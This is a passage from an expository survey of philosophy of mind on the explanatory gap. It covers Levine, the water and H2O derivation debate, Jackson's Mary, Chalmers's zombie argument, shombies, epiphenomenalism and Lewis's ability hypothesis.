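Not everything has an explanation. The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of the attraction between masses, and Levine had heard that physicists cannot derive its value from any more basic law. Nobody thinks this undermines the explanation of why things fall. Perhaps it is likewise just a fact about the world that C-fibre firing hurts.

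Levine admitted that he had no theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable, but he thought experience differs from the gravitational constant, G. G belongs to fundamental physics, where explanations have to stop somewhere, whereas experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems such as brains. It would be odd for a basic fact about the universe to appear first at that level. Physicalism, as Levine understood it, also implies that some physical mechanism makes each higher-level phenomenon intelligible, so brute facts like the value of G should not occur in psychology.

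This answer works only against physicalists. Broad was willing to accept ultimate laws linking particles to smells, and someone who thinks experience is non-physical can take such laws to be as basic as gravity. A physicalist can instead deny that the connection between pain and C-fibre firing is a fact that could need explaining. If pain just is C-fibre firing, there are not two things to connect. Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on how ordinary identities, such as water being H2O, contribute to explanations.

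### Deriving water

In 1993 Levine used the boiling of water to clarify what he meant by an explanation. Water boils because some of its molecules move fast enough to escape the forces that hold the liquid together. The escaping molecules exert more pressure as the liquid gets hotter. At 100°C at sea level, this pressure equals atmospheric pressure, so bubbles of vapour form inside the liquid and burst at the surface. Levine claimed that anyone who understood this explanation in enough detail would find it inconceivable that H2O could fail to boil at that temperature if the rest of chemistry stayed the same.

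We can conceive of the reverse, since some other substance might have had all the familiar properties of water. With pain, we can conceive of both pain without C-fibre firing and C-fibre firing without pain. Levine took this as a sign that an explanation is missing. In his view, to explain something is to show why it must be so given the underlying facts, and if we can still conceive of those facts without it, we have not fully explained it.

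Levine's account relies on concepts in its first step, where we work out what role something must play to count as water. He acknowledged that he had no theory of concepts to support this step. He could not see how to separate the beliefs that define water from our other beliefs about it. But if all of them help to define it, then each discovery changes the concept, and the chemists who found that water is H2O were not learning about what people had previously called "water".

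Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that no such first step is needed, because even the facts about water do not follow from physics by reasoning alone. Polger explains in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that some arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast between experience and cases like water. If nobody can derive the facts about water from physics either, the failure to derive facts about pain does not distinguish pain from water.

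Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that one can derive the facts about water, given enough information. They started from P, the complete physical truth, and added three things: all the truths about what experiences are like, a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what this description requires, and a marker that tells the reader "you are here, and it is now". Someone who knew all this and could calculate without limit might reason as follows:

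1. Particles with certain masses, positions and velocities obey certain laws. (This comes from P.)
2. So on one planet, H2O molecules form a liquid that fills the seas, falls from clouds and gives off bubbles of vapour at 100°C at sea level. (This follows from line 1 by calculation.)
3. This liquid looks clear to the planet's inhabitants and has little taste. (This comes from the truths about experience, together with line 2.)
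4. I live on that planet, now. (This comes from the marker.)
5. No other substance, physical or non-physical, plays the same part here. (This comes from lines 1 to 3 and the statement that there is nothing more.)
6. So the clear, nearly tasteless liquid in the seas around me is H2O. (This follows from lines 2 to 5.)
7. So water is H2O.

The main dispute is over the step from line 6 to line 7, where the word "water" first appears. Chalmers and Jackson hold that anyone who understands the word can take this step by reflection. Block and Stalnaker hold that it draws on further knowledge of the world.

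One objection is that the step needs a definition of water, and every proposed definition fails. For example, if two different liquids filled the lakes in equal amounts, we would say there were two kinds of water, so "the only watery liquid around here" is not what "water" means. Chalmers and Jackson agree that water probably has no exact definition, but they deny that the step needs one. They support this with an example about knowledge. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones in fact has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most people can see that Smith's belief is true and justified but is not knowledge, even though philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge.

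Block and Stalnaker also appealed to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves like water. They argued that someone on Earth who reads a complete physical theory cannot conclude that water is H2O, because for all she knows she lives on a planet like Twin Earth. Line 4 answers this by specifying where she is. They also imagined "ghost heat", a non-physical substance with the same effects as molecular motion. If it existed, there would be two kinds of heat. Physics alone cannot rule this out, but adding the statement that there is nothing more does, as line 5 does for water.

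A harder objection is that armchair reasoning is not always a priori. Block and Stalnaker argued that when we judge what would count as water, we rely on theories and principles absorbed from science, such as a preference for simple classifications. When scientists found that samples of jade consisted of two different minerals, they decided that there were two kinds of jade, but the meaning of the word may not have determined that decision.

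Chalmers and Jackson replied that experience may cause us to have a concept without justifying the way we apply it. Even if our judgements about water rested on the belief that the world is simple, we could still read a description of a complicated world and judge what would be water if the description were true. That belief cannot justify this judgement, because the description contradicts it. Where a full description leaves open how a concept applies, as it may have done in some historical cases, they say the concept was indeterminate and people later refined it.

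This reply is convincing about particular beliefs but less so about principles of classification, since someone could use those to judge any description. If a preference for simple classifications is part of reason or of the concept of water, the step to line 7 is a priori. But if people learned that preference from the success of past science, Block and Stalnaker may still be right.

Even if the derivation succeeds, it does not explain water in purely physical terms, because line 3 assumes truths about experience. Chalmers and Jackson accept this, and say that scientists explain the objective side of colour and heat but put off explaining how these appear to us. To explain experience in the same way, one would have to derive truths like line 3 from the physical facts, and nothing in the reasoning about water suggests how to do that.

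### Whether identities need explaining

Papineau (2011), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, doubts that anyone can derive "water is H2O" by reasoning alone, because he doubts that "water" has the right kind of descriptive meaning. He thinks the point is clearer with names. Nobody can deduce from physics that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, yet no one feels that this identity leaves anything unexplained. We can ask why Twain had two names, but it makes no sense to ask why he was Clemens. Identities could not have been otherwise, so in Papineau's view they do not call for explanation.

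Papineau also argues that deriving an identity would add nothing to an explanation. Suppose scientists accept that pain is C-fibre firing because the two occur together and have the same causes and effects. They can then explain why injury causes pain and why pain causes avoidance by showing how injury makes C-fibres fire and how that firing causes avoidance. The explanation is the same whether they deduced the identity or inferred it from evidence.

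Papineau thinks a sense of mystery remains because people do not really believe that experiences are brain processes. Even physicalists say that brain processes "generate" experiences or "give rise to" them, which is how we describe a cause and its effect, such as fire and smoke, and not an identity, such as H2O and water. Cicero and Tully were the same man, so the idea of Cicero existing without Tully strikes us as absurd, but the idea of C-fibre firing without pain does not strike even physicalists that way, at least at first. Papineau compares the intuition that brain processes and experiences are distinct to the feeling that the ground beneath us is still, which persists although we know that the earth moves. He suspects that the intuition comes from the way human minds work, perhaps from how we think about our own experiences.

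Chalmers and Jackson answer that the slogan "identities need no explaining" confuses what makes an identity true with what shows that it is true. Nothing makes Twain identical to Clemens, but other facts show that he is. Someone who knew that a man named Samuel Clemens at birth had written *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and who knew how people came to use both names, could work out the identity. But if pain is C-fibre firing and no set of physical facts implies that it is, we have to accept the identity as a starting point. It would then play the same role in explanations as a basic law linking brain states to experiences, although the identity would involve only one thing, not two. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that such a theory would have the ontology of physicalism but the explanatory structure of dualism, the view that experience is something in addition to the physical.

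Levine's later reply, as Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* summarises his view, is that someone who accepts that heat is molecular motion has nothing further to ask, but someone who accepts that pain is C-fibre firing can still ask why the firing feels this way, or why it feels like anything. The reply depends only on this difference, not on deriving water from physics.

Papineau accepts that observation but disagrees about its cause. He predicts that someone who fully believed that pain is C-fibre firing would have no question left. Such a person could in principle settle the matter, but Papineau thinks almost nobody fully believes it, so the test is hard to carry out. Levine's aliens raise a difficulty for Papineau that does not depend on anyone's intuitions. His evidence is that pain and C-fibre firing occur together and have the same causes and effects, but this supports the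 broader identity of pain with C-fibres or D-valves just as well.

One can also reject the demand for a derivation and still find the connection puzzling. Ten years after his paper with Stalnaker, Block wrote in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness* (2009) that we have no idea why the neural basis of an experience goes with that experience rather than with a different one or none at all.

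### What each side means by explanation

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for explanation.

| | What explains a phenomenon | What follows for "pain is C-fibre firing" |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | Underlying facts that make clear why it must be as it is | It may be true, but it does not explain how pain feels |
| Chalmers and Jackson | More basic truths from which one could deduce it by reasoning alone | If nobody can deduce it, it explains no more than a basic law would |
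| Block and Stalnaker | Physical facts together with identities inferred from evidence | It can explain pain without a derivation |
| Papineau | An account of its causes and effects, using identities supported by evidence | It leaves nothing unexplained once we believe it |

Taylor (2016), in *Explanation and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that philosophers have no good reason to favor deduction over other kinds of explanation when explaining experience. On her view there is no single explanatory gap, and whether one exists depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Physiology may completely answer a doctor who asks what causes a patient's pain, but someone who asks why those physiological processes hurt wants a different kind of explanation.

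Levine did not think deduction was enough in any case. In 1983 he noted that one could use "pain is C-fibre firing" as a premise to deduce that a particular person is in pain. Like the table that pairs brain states with flavours, this deduction would not explain the connection between C-fibre firing and pain.

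## From a gap in understanding to a refutation of physicalism

In 1983 Levine held that physicalism could be true despite the explanatory gap. Two well-known arguments conclude that physicalism is false. Jackson's knowledge argument starts from what someone with complete physical knowledge would still not know. Chalmers's conceivability argument starts from the idea of a world that matches ours physically but lacks experience.

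### Fred and Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) argued that experiences have qualia, features that no amount of physical information includes. He thought it obvious that no physical description could capture the smell of a rose, and that physicalism was therefore false. But many people do not find this obvious, so he looked for an argument from premises they would accept.

His first case was Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time, even after someone shuffles them out of his sight. Fred says he sees two colours where other people see only red, and that they differ as much as yellow and blue. Investigators find that his visual system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum. Jackson argued that they could learn everything physical about Fred and still not know what his extra colour looks like. If surgeons could then give everyone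 a visual system like Fred's, people would be eager to find out. Jackson concluded that they could not have known everything about Fred before.

Jackson's example of Mary makes the same point with familiar colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, using a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical facts about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads someone to say "the sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something.

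Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, stated the argument more exactly:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them on her release.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

The argument concerns other people's experiences because Mary had no experience of red to know about before her release. Physicalists can accept that she learns about her own new experience. But other people were seeing red all along, and she did not know what it was like for them. Gertler points out in *The Knowledge Argument* (2005) that the argument would still work if Mary had hallucinated red in her room, as long as she could not tell that this was the experience other people have when they look at tomatoes.

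Jackson distinguished his argument from Nagel's in two ways. First, he said that we lack knowledge of a property of Fred's experience, not of what it is like to be Fred. After the operation we would know that property but still not know "from the inside" what it is to be him. Second, Jackson took Nagel to be saying that a bat's experience is too unlike ours for us to imagine. He saw this as little threat to physicalism, because physicalism is not a claim about what humans can imagine. If physicalism were true, Mary would already know and would not need to imagine anything.

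The clearer difference between Nagel and Jackson is in their conclusions. Nagel thought nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, whereas Jackson concluded that it was false. Jackson's contrast between knowing about Fred's experience and knowing what it is like to be Fred does not separate them very clearly, because Nagel's points of view are types that many individuals can share. Gertler notes that Nagel's argument also raises doubts about whether we can know what using echolocation is like in general.

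### Objections to the knowledge argument

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He thinks we underestimate how much she would know if she knew all the physical facts. Suppose someone tries to trick her on her release by showing her a blue banana. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how she might detect the trick by scanning her own brain and recognising the processes that occur when people see blue. But this shows only that she could name the colour once she had seen it. Gertler holds that being able to scan one's brain during a colour experience amounts to leaving the room. She also reports a more general reply to Dennett, that we need only understand what kind of facts Mary knows, not hold them all in mind.

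Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism too. If a dualist lectured Mary over black-and-white television about non-physical qualia and the laws that govern them, she would still learn something on her release. Jackson replied that such lectures could not tell her everything about qualia, so she would not have the complete dualist account. But it is plausible that she could learn all of physics this way.

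Some physicalists say that Mary gains an ability, such as recognising red, rather than knowledge of a fact. Others compare her to John, who knew that John was in Amsterdam but did not realise that he himself was. Chalmers argues in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that the cases differ. An observer with complete physical knowledge would know exactly where John was and would lack nothing that John later learned. But the same observer might be just as ignorant as Mary of what seeing red will be like for her. This answers the comparison with John, although Mary might still learn an old fact in some other new way.

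One can also dispute the premise that Mary knows everything physical. If what it is like to see red is a physical fact, then there is a physical fact she does not know. Chalmers avoids this objection by saying only that she knows the facts of the physical sciences, such as microphysics, and whatever she can deduce from them. Her ignorance then shows that some facts about experience cannot be deduced from what she knows. Refuting physicalism requires the further premise that the physical facts do not determine any fact that cannot be deduced from them.

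A posteriori physicalists reject this addition and point to water, whose identity with H2O is necessary but not a priori. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson replied in 1995 that the facts about water can be deduced from a full enough physical account, and that if physicalism were true, the facts about experience could be too. This reply depends on the deduction about water, which Block and Stalnaker dispute.

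Mary may also be unable to deduce what red is like only because she lacks the concept of that experience, as Broad's archangel may have lacked the concept of the smell of ammonia. Chalmers accepts that this is a weakness in the argument. Overcoming it would require showing that even someone who had the concept could not always deduce what other people experience. The conceivability argument tries to show this directly.

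### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. It walks, talks and complains of toothache as the person does, but there is nothing it is like to be the zombie. In its simplest form, Chalmers's argument runs:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
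4. So physicalism is false.

As before, P is the complete physical truth and Q is some truth about experience. The argument can use a single physical duplicate of a person instead of a whole world of zombies. It is enough to conceive that the duplicate briefly experiences a slightly different shade than the original person does at one point in the background of the visual field.

Jackson discussed a similar argument in 1982 but preferred not to rely on it, because some people sincerely deny that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack consciousness. He noted that even Robert Kirk, who had once found the idea convincing, had come to doubt it.

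A common objection is that zombies seem conceivable only because we know too little science. Dennett imagines someone insisting that all of an organism's functions could occur without life. This would now strike us as confused, and talk of zombies may be confused in the same way. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replies that the things that needed explaining about life were always functions, such as reproduction and adaptation. Even the vitalists, who thought living things needed a special non-physical force, were asking how a mere physical system could perform these functions. Consciousness, by contrast, seems to involve something besides functions that needs explaining. This reply undermines the analogy but does not prove that zombies are coherent, because an a priori physicalist can still deny that experience involves anything beyond functions.

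### What "ideally" excludes

A claim can be contradictory even if nobody has noticed the contradiction. Most people cannot see at once that denying a complicated mathematical theorem leads to a contradiction, but the theorem still could not be false. So Chalmers appeals only to what is ideally conceivable, meaning what no a priori reasoning could rule out, however long and careful. This standard excludes anything that seems conceivable only because we have miscalculated, lost track of a long argument or not yet found a proof.

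Ordinary people are not perfect reasoners, but Chalmers argues that they can sometimes know what a perfect reasoner could rule out. For example, we know that even a perfect reasoner could not work out without observation that there is a table in this room. In the case of zombies, he argues that physics describes only structure and change, so we could deduce facts about experience from it only if our concepts of experience were linked to concepts of structure and change. The only plausible link he can find is to define experience by its functional role, and he thinks this definition is wrong. If he is right, no future discovery in neuroscience will reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

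Even an ideal reasoner may not know facts that only observation could reveal. No amount of reasoning could establish that water is H2O, so it is ideally conceivable that water is not H2O. Yet if Kripke is right, it is impossible for water not to be H2O. To defend the step from conceivable to possible, Chalmers must therefore explain what we are conceiving of in such cases.

### Two ways of considering a world

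Chalmers answers with two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which a word can have two kinds of reference in any imagined world. Suppose there is a world with no H2O, where the seas are filled with XYZ, the watery liquid of Twin Earth. If this turns out to be our own world, we would have to conclude that "water" refers to XYZ. But if we accept that our seas contain H2O, then on Kripke's view there would have been no water if our world had been like this one instead.

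| What we imagine | If this turns out to be our own world | If our world is as we believe and this is only an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ fills the seas, and there is no H2O | Water is XYZ | There is no water, only something like it |
| Someone feels just what we feel in pain, but no C-fibres fire | That person is in pain | That person is in pain |

When we conceive that water is not H2O, we are therefore thinking of a world that really is possible. We would be wrong to say that this world, considered as an alternative to ours, contains water that is not H2O. Chalmers argues that all of Kripke's examples work like this. He proposes that for every ideally conceivable statement, there is a possible world that would make the statement true if it turned out to be ours.

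If zombies are ideally conceivable, then some possible world would make P true and Q false if it turned out to be ours. But physicalism is a claim about alternatives to our world, namely that the physical facts could not have been as they are without experience. A physicalist might try to redescribe the zombie world as we redescribed the XYZ world, by saying that it contains pain but not the appearance of pain. This fails because, as Kripke argued, anything that feels like pain is pain. So "pain" refers to the same thing whether we consider a world as our own or as an alternative to ours.

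We may instead be misdescribing the physical side of the zombie world. Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. In another world, some other property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do the same things. If the zombie world contains schmass instead of mass, it is not a true physical duplicate of ours. But this protects physicalism only if experience depends on what mass is in itself, apart from anything it does. Chalmers calls this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. He therefore concludes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true, and he allows that Russellian monism might count as an unusual form of physicalism.

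### Whether everything coherent is possible

A posteriori physicalists usually object to the second premise. They accept that nobody could rule out zombies by reasoning alone, but say that zombies are still impossible, whichever way we consider the world. The case would then differ from that of water, because there would be no possible world that we had misdescribed. Chalmers calls such a truth a strong necessity and argues that there are no clear examples.

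One candidate is the existence of God. Some people hold that an all-knowing being exists necessarily, and that nobody could establish this by reasoning alone. If they are right, a world without such a being is coherent but impossible. Chalmers rejects the view, and adds that this kind of necessity would not help physicalists, because even if the physical facts could not have obtained without God, God would not be physical.

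Chalmers also argues from the purpose of talking about possible worlds. A scientist who compares rival laws of nature reasons about many coherent possibilities, and we need all of them to make sense of her thinking. Chalmers sees no use for a further, narrower set of worlds that are "really" possible. He also asks why conceiving should be any guide to such a set, since it might contain only one world, or 37.

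Chalmers's opponents can answer that we do understand the question of whether a coherent story could really have been true, and that the evidence for physicalism gives us reason to think the zombie story could not. Chalmers grants that such evidence counts for something, but thinks his opponents must still explain what this kind of possibility is, beyond coherence. The second premise therefore depends on a disputed theory of possibility, and someone can reject that premise even if they find zombies coherent.

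### Shombies

Some physicalists use the same method against dualism. They ask us to conceive of a "shombie", a being that is physically identical to one of us, contains nothing non-physical and has the same experiences. We can suppose that we ourselves are shombies without apparent contradiction.

If shombies are possible, the physical facts of our world are enough for experience. No world could then contain those facts without experience, so zombies would be impossible. Zombies and shombies therefore cannot both be possible, and if everything ideally conceivable is possible, they cannot both be ideally conceivable either. As Cortesi (2026) explains in *The Conceivability Wars*, defenders of the shombie argument do not claim to have refuted dualism. They usually conclude either that conceivability does not guarantee possibility or that a priori arguments cannot settle the debate.

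Chalmers replies that physicalism about experience may be conceivable only in the weak sense that we cannot immediately rule it out. He notes that many people find it very hard to imagine experience as a physical process, but he does not think this is obvious enough to use as a premise against physicalism.

To conceive of a shombie, we must conceive that its headache involves nothing beyond the physical. Imagining someone with a normal brain and a headache is not enough, because a dualist can imagine that too. But a physicalist can raise a similar doubt about zombies, since imagining a body that walks and talks does not settle whether it feels anything. Chalmers says that imagining a world without consciousness is no more problematic than imagining one without angels. The comparison works only if we can take away experience, like angels, and leave everything physical in place, which physicalists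 deny.

Cortesi argues that the two sides are not as evenly matched as they seem. Chalmers's main version of the argument assumes that "pain" refers to the same thing on both ways of considering a world. Cortesi thinks this implies a thesis he calls phenomenal essentialism, which says that by thinking of an experience in terms of how it feels, one can grasp what it essentially is. He then reasons as follows:

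1. If shombies are ideally conceivable and whatever is ideally conceivable is possible, zombies are not ideally conceivable.
2. A perfect reasoner could then deduce every experience from the physical facts, which would mean that each experience is nothing more than something physical.
3. But if phenomenal essentialism is true, the whole nature of an experience is how it feels.
4. So the whole nature of some physical things would be how they feel, and we could discover it by introspection.

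Most physicalists would reject that conclusion. Cortesi cites the philosopher David Lewis's remark that neurophysiological discoveries cannot be so easy to make. Cortesi concludes that physicalists who think zombies are ideally inconceivable must either deny phenomenal essentialism or accept that experiences are more than their physical basis. He finds the denial implausible because it would mean that an excruciating sensation might not be pain.

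That example suggests that hurting is essential to pain, which is a weaker claim than the argument needs. Pain could also have a physical nature that introspection does not reveal. Cortesi replies that we could not then grasp what pain essentially is just by attending to how it feels. That is true, but a physicalist can accept that whatever hurts is pain without accepting that hurting is all there is to pain. Cortesi also leaves open whether phenomenal essentialism is consistent with a posteriori physicalism, which rejects the inference from conceivability to possibility.

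### Levine's change of view

Levine never accepted that conceiving of zombies proves them possible, but he came to see the explanatory gap as a positive argument against physicalism. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his collection *Quality and Content* (2018) quotes him as saying that he has moved closer to Chalmers, though he considers the argument "essentially abductive", whereas Chalmers considers it "demonstrative".

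A demonstrative argument is meant to be a proof, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An abductive argument infers whatever would best explain the evidence. For example, a doctor may infer from a rash and a fever that a patient has measles. The inference may be good even if a later test shows that the patient has something else.

The argument's evidence is the repeated failure to explain experience physically, which is what we should expect if experience is not physical. Physicalists need another explanation for this failure. Levine thinks their attempts to give one have so far left out acquaintance, our direct awareness of what our experiences are like. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he says that if physical mechanisms cannot explain acquaintance, it may be a brute relation, in which case physicalism would be false.

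Levine's argument does not need the premise that everything ideally conceivable is possible. Chalmers uses the possibility of zombies to refute physicalism, whereas for Levine that possibility would follow from the view that experience is not physical. But Levine's conclusion is less secure, because a good physicalist explanation of the gap would undermine it even if zombies remained conceivable.

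Levine also disagrees with Chalmers about why some a posteriori truths are necessary. He agrees that we should avoid brute necessities, but he thinks we can explain why water must be H2O without two-dimensional semantics. He argues that if water and H2O are the same thing, the necessity follows from logic alone. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article objects that this reasoning would make contingent identities necessary too. If we ignore transplants and ties, the tallest person with a liver is the tallest person with a kidney, but this could have been false. To explain why the water identity is necessary and this one is not, we have to consider how the words refer. This is a problem for Levine's account of necessity, but his abductive argument does not depend on that account.

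Closer To Truth reports that by 2019 Levine said he "strongly incline[s]" to strong emergentism, the view that experiences arise from physical states according to basic laws that physics does not include. On this view, zombies are possible but would violate the laws of our world. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) used the term "meta-problem" for the problem of explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. Levine (2019) contributed to the debate about this problem in *On the Meta-Problem*, where he argued that understanding acquaintance is the key to both consciousness and the meta-problem, although he thought that serious mysteries about acquaintance remained.

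### How a non-physical experience could affect behaviour

When you burn your hand, the pain seems to make you pull it away. But if every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then nerve signals and brain activity are enough to move your hand. If the pain is not physical, either it does not affect the movement or the movement has two sufficient causes. The same would be true whenever anyone acted on a feeling. According to Closer To Truth, this problem was Levine's main reason for favouring physicalism in 2001.

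Jackson accepted in 1982 that qualia might have no physical effects, a view known as epiphenomenalism. He allowed that they might still affect other mental states. He answered three objections:

- **It seems obvious that pain causes avoidance.** In a western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back the image of John Wayne's head, but the projector and film produce both images. A brain process might similarly cause both the pain and the avoidance.
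- **Useless qualia would not have evolved.** A polar bear's coat is heavy, which slows the bear down, but a warm coat could not have evolved without being heavy. Qualia might likewise be by-products of useful brain processes.
- **We could not infer other people's experiences from their behaviour.** Someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won can infer that *The Telegraph* reported it too, although neither report caused the other. We might similarly infer from people's behaviour what is happening in their brains, and from that what they are feeling.

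These replies show that epiphenomenalism is coherent, but they do not remove its strangest consequence. If the feeling of pain has no physical effects, it does not help cause someone to say "it hurts". When Mary sees the tomato and exclaims that she never knew red was like this, what red is like for her would not help cause her words. Jackson later gave up the knowledge argument and, in *Postscript on Qualia*, held that one could in principle deduce the redness of our experiences from the physical facts.

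Zombies raise the same difficulty, because a zombie philosopher would publish the same arguments against physicalism as a conscious one. Katalin Balog objects that these arguments would lead zombies to a false conclusion about their own purely physical world, so the arguments must be flawed. Chalmers replies that the zombies' arguments rely on a false premise, namely that someone is conscious. This answers the charge of bad reasoning. But if physical causes fully explain what the zombie writes, they also explain what its conscious twin writes, and the twin's experiences seem to make no difference to the writing.

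Chalmers points out that opponents of physicalism need not accept epiphenomenalism. Non-physical experiences might act on the brain, in which case a physical duplicate without them would have gaps in the causes of its behaviour. Physical causes would then not fully account for what brains do. Russellian monists can instead say that experience is part of the underlying nature of matter and so helps to produce whatever matter does. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch suggests that if experiences have causal powers of their own, it need not be a coincidence that our judgements about them are right.

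Levine's emergentism faces the same difficulty. In 2019 he acknowledged the related puzzle of how our acquaintance with the contents of experience can provide data for a theory of experience. The difficulty affects his argument more directly than it affects Chalmers's. Chalmers offers a proof, and if its premises are true, we must accept the conclusion, however awkward, although an awkward conclusion may lead us to doubt a premise. Levine's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it must take all the evidence into account, including the apparent effects of pain on what people say and do.

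## Whether knowing what an experience is like is knowing a fact

Jackson argued that Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, learns a fact when she first sees red, because she comes to know what seeing red is like. His argument assumes that knowing what an experience is like is knowing a fact. Some philosophers instead compare this knowledge with being able to do something, or with knowing a person or a city.

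### What the words report

English grammar seems to favour Jackson. "Hannah knows where Bill is" means that there is some place such that Hannah knows Bill is there, so she knows an answer to the question "Where is Bill?". "Hannah knows what it is like to ride a bike" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to "What is it like to ride a bike?".

In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath (2024) adopts the philosopher Daniel Stoljar's account of an answer to the question of what something is like. On this account, the answer describes how an event affects someone, usually how it makes them feel. The person who feels need not be the person who acts. A father might say that it is nerve-racking for him when his son rides a bike. The effect need not be a feeling either, since someone who asks what leaving the European Union has been like for the United Kingdom may be asking about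 its economy.

Cath sets out two conditions on this kind of knowledge, both of which seem plausible:

- The experience condition: you know what it is like to do something only if you have had the experience of doing it.
- The answer condition: you know what it is like to do something only if you know an answer to the question "What is it like?".

The conditions are compatible, but they suggest opposite views. People can usually pass on answers. If Sarah tells Sam that the play starts at eight, Sam knows when it starts. People can also know truths about things they have never had, as Cath knows that houses are overpriced without having owned one. If knowing what durian tastes like were just knowing a truth about its taste, it would be hard to see why anyone would have to eat it first. The experience condition therefore suggests that this knowledge is not knowledge of truths.

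Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, points out that "what it is like to see red" can stand for a question, as in "Mary wonders what it is like to see red", or for a type of experience, as in "Mary loves what it is like to see red". "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can therefore mean that she knows the answer to the question or that she knows the experience.

Some languages use different verbs for the two readings. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* gives the example of French, which uses *savoir* for knowing an answer and *connaître* for knowing a person or thing. English uses "know" for both, so "My dog knows who I am thinking of" can be true just because the dog knows that person, even if it knows nothing about the speaker's thoughts. Grammar alone therefore does not show that Mary learns a fact.

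### Knowledge as ability

In 1980 Laurence Nemirow proposed what became known as the ability hypothesis, that understanding an experience consists in being able to imagine it. David Lewis defended it in *Philosophical Papers* (1983) with the example of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite does not know what it tastes like, and no lesson in physics or physiology will teach them. Opponents of physicalism infer that tasting it supplies a kind of information that physics leaves out.

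Lewis agreed about the lessons but denied that the taster gains any information. He held that the taster gains the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict their own behaviour by imagining it, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis listed the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

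Lewis used "information" to mean something that rules out a possibility. When Sam learns that the play starts at eight, he can rule out that it starts at nine. If tasting Vegemite ruled out a possibility that all the physical facts had left open, physicalism would be false, so Lewis held that tasting it rules out no such possibility.

As Schwarz points out in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Lewis accepted that Mary may acquire new concepts as well as abilities, and that she can think "this is an experience of red" only when she sees red. But someone who learns Russian also acquires new ways of representing things, and nobody supposes that some facts are available only to people who know Russian.

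If the ability hypothesis is right, the knowledge argument does not threaten physicalism. A book could not teach Mary what red is like, for the same ordinary reason that it could not teach her to ride a bike. Lewis thought that someone could know what a skunk smells like without having smelled one, if surgery or magic put their brain into the state that smelling a skunk normally produces. On his view, having an experience is necessary for knowing what it is like only in normal circumstances.

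### A data bank and a pattern recogniser

Lewis imagined a device that combines two machines. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell it, reasons with that information and answers questions. The other recognises patterns by making a template from each pattern it is shown and comparing later patterns with that template.

Suppose the data bank contains a full description of a pattern the device has never encountered. The device can answer questions about the pattern but has no template for recognising it. It would need a third faculty to make templates from descriptions, and there is no reason it must have one. When the device finally encounters the pattern, it makes a template and gains an ability but no information. Lewis suggested that we might be rather like this device.

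The example shows that a purely physical system could have complete information about something and still gain from encountering it. So Mary's gain does not prove that her information was incomplete. The example also suggests that her difficulty may come from how humans are built, since a creature that could make templates from descriptions might learn the taste of Vegemite from a book.

But Lewis's example does not show that we are like the device. Nothing in his description implies that the device experiences anything when it is exposed to a pattern. An opponent can accept everything he says about the device and still hold that Mary gains more than a template, because she also learns how red looks.

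### Whether the abilities depend on the knowledge

Defenders of the ability hypothesis compare Mary's new knowledge with skills such as wiggling one's ears (Nemirow), using chopsticks (Lewis) or riding a bike (D. H. Mellor). People can't learn these skills from books alone, yet nobody concludes from this that they involve non-physical facts. Coleman (2009) argues in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* that the comparison explains nothing, because learning each skill depends on learning how something feels.

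Someone learning to ride a bike has to find out how toppling and being balanced feel, and then use these feelings to stay upright. People learning to use chopsticks watch their fingers until they can tell by feel that the grip is right. Even a skilled ear-wiggler may practise in front of a mirror to learn how the right movement feels. If Coleman is right, we cannot learn these skills from books because we cannot learn what the sensations are like that way, which is what was puzzling about Mary.

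Coleman concludes that calling Mary's knowledge an ability leaves open whether she learns a fact, since acquiring the ability may involve learning one.

A defender of Lewis can reply that cyclists must have sensations of balance and respond to them, but need not first know anything about them. Lewis's device must be exposed to a pattern to make a template, but it needs no prior knowledge of the pattern. A robot might even ride a bike without feeling anything. Coleman dismisses the robot example because Mary is human and acquires her abilities as humans do. That is fair, but his claim is then about how people acquire skills, not about what a skill is. His argument is most convincing if noticing a sensation is already a kind of knowledge, which Lewis need not accept.

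### Knowledge without the abilities

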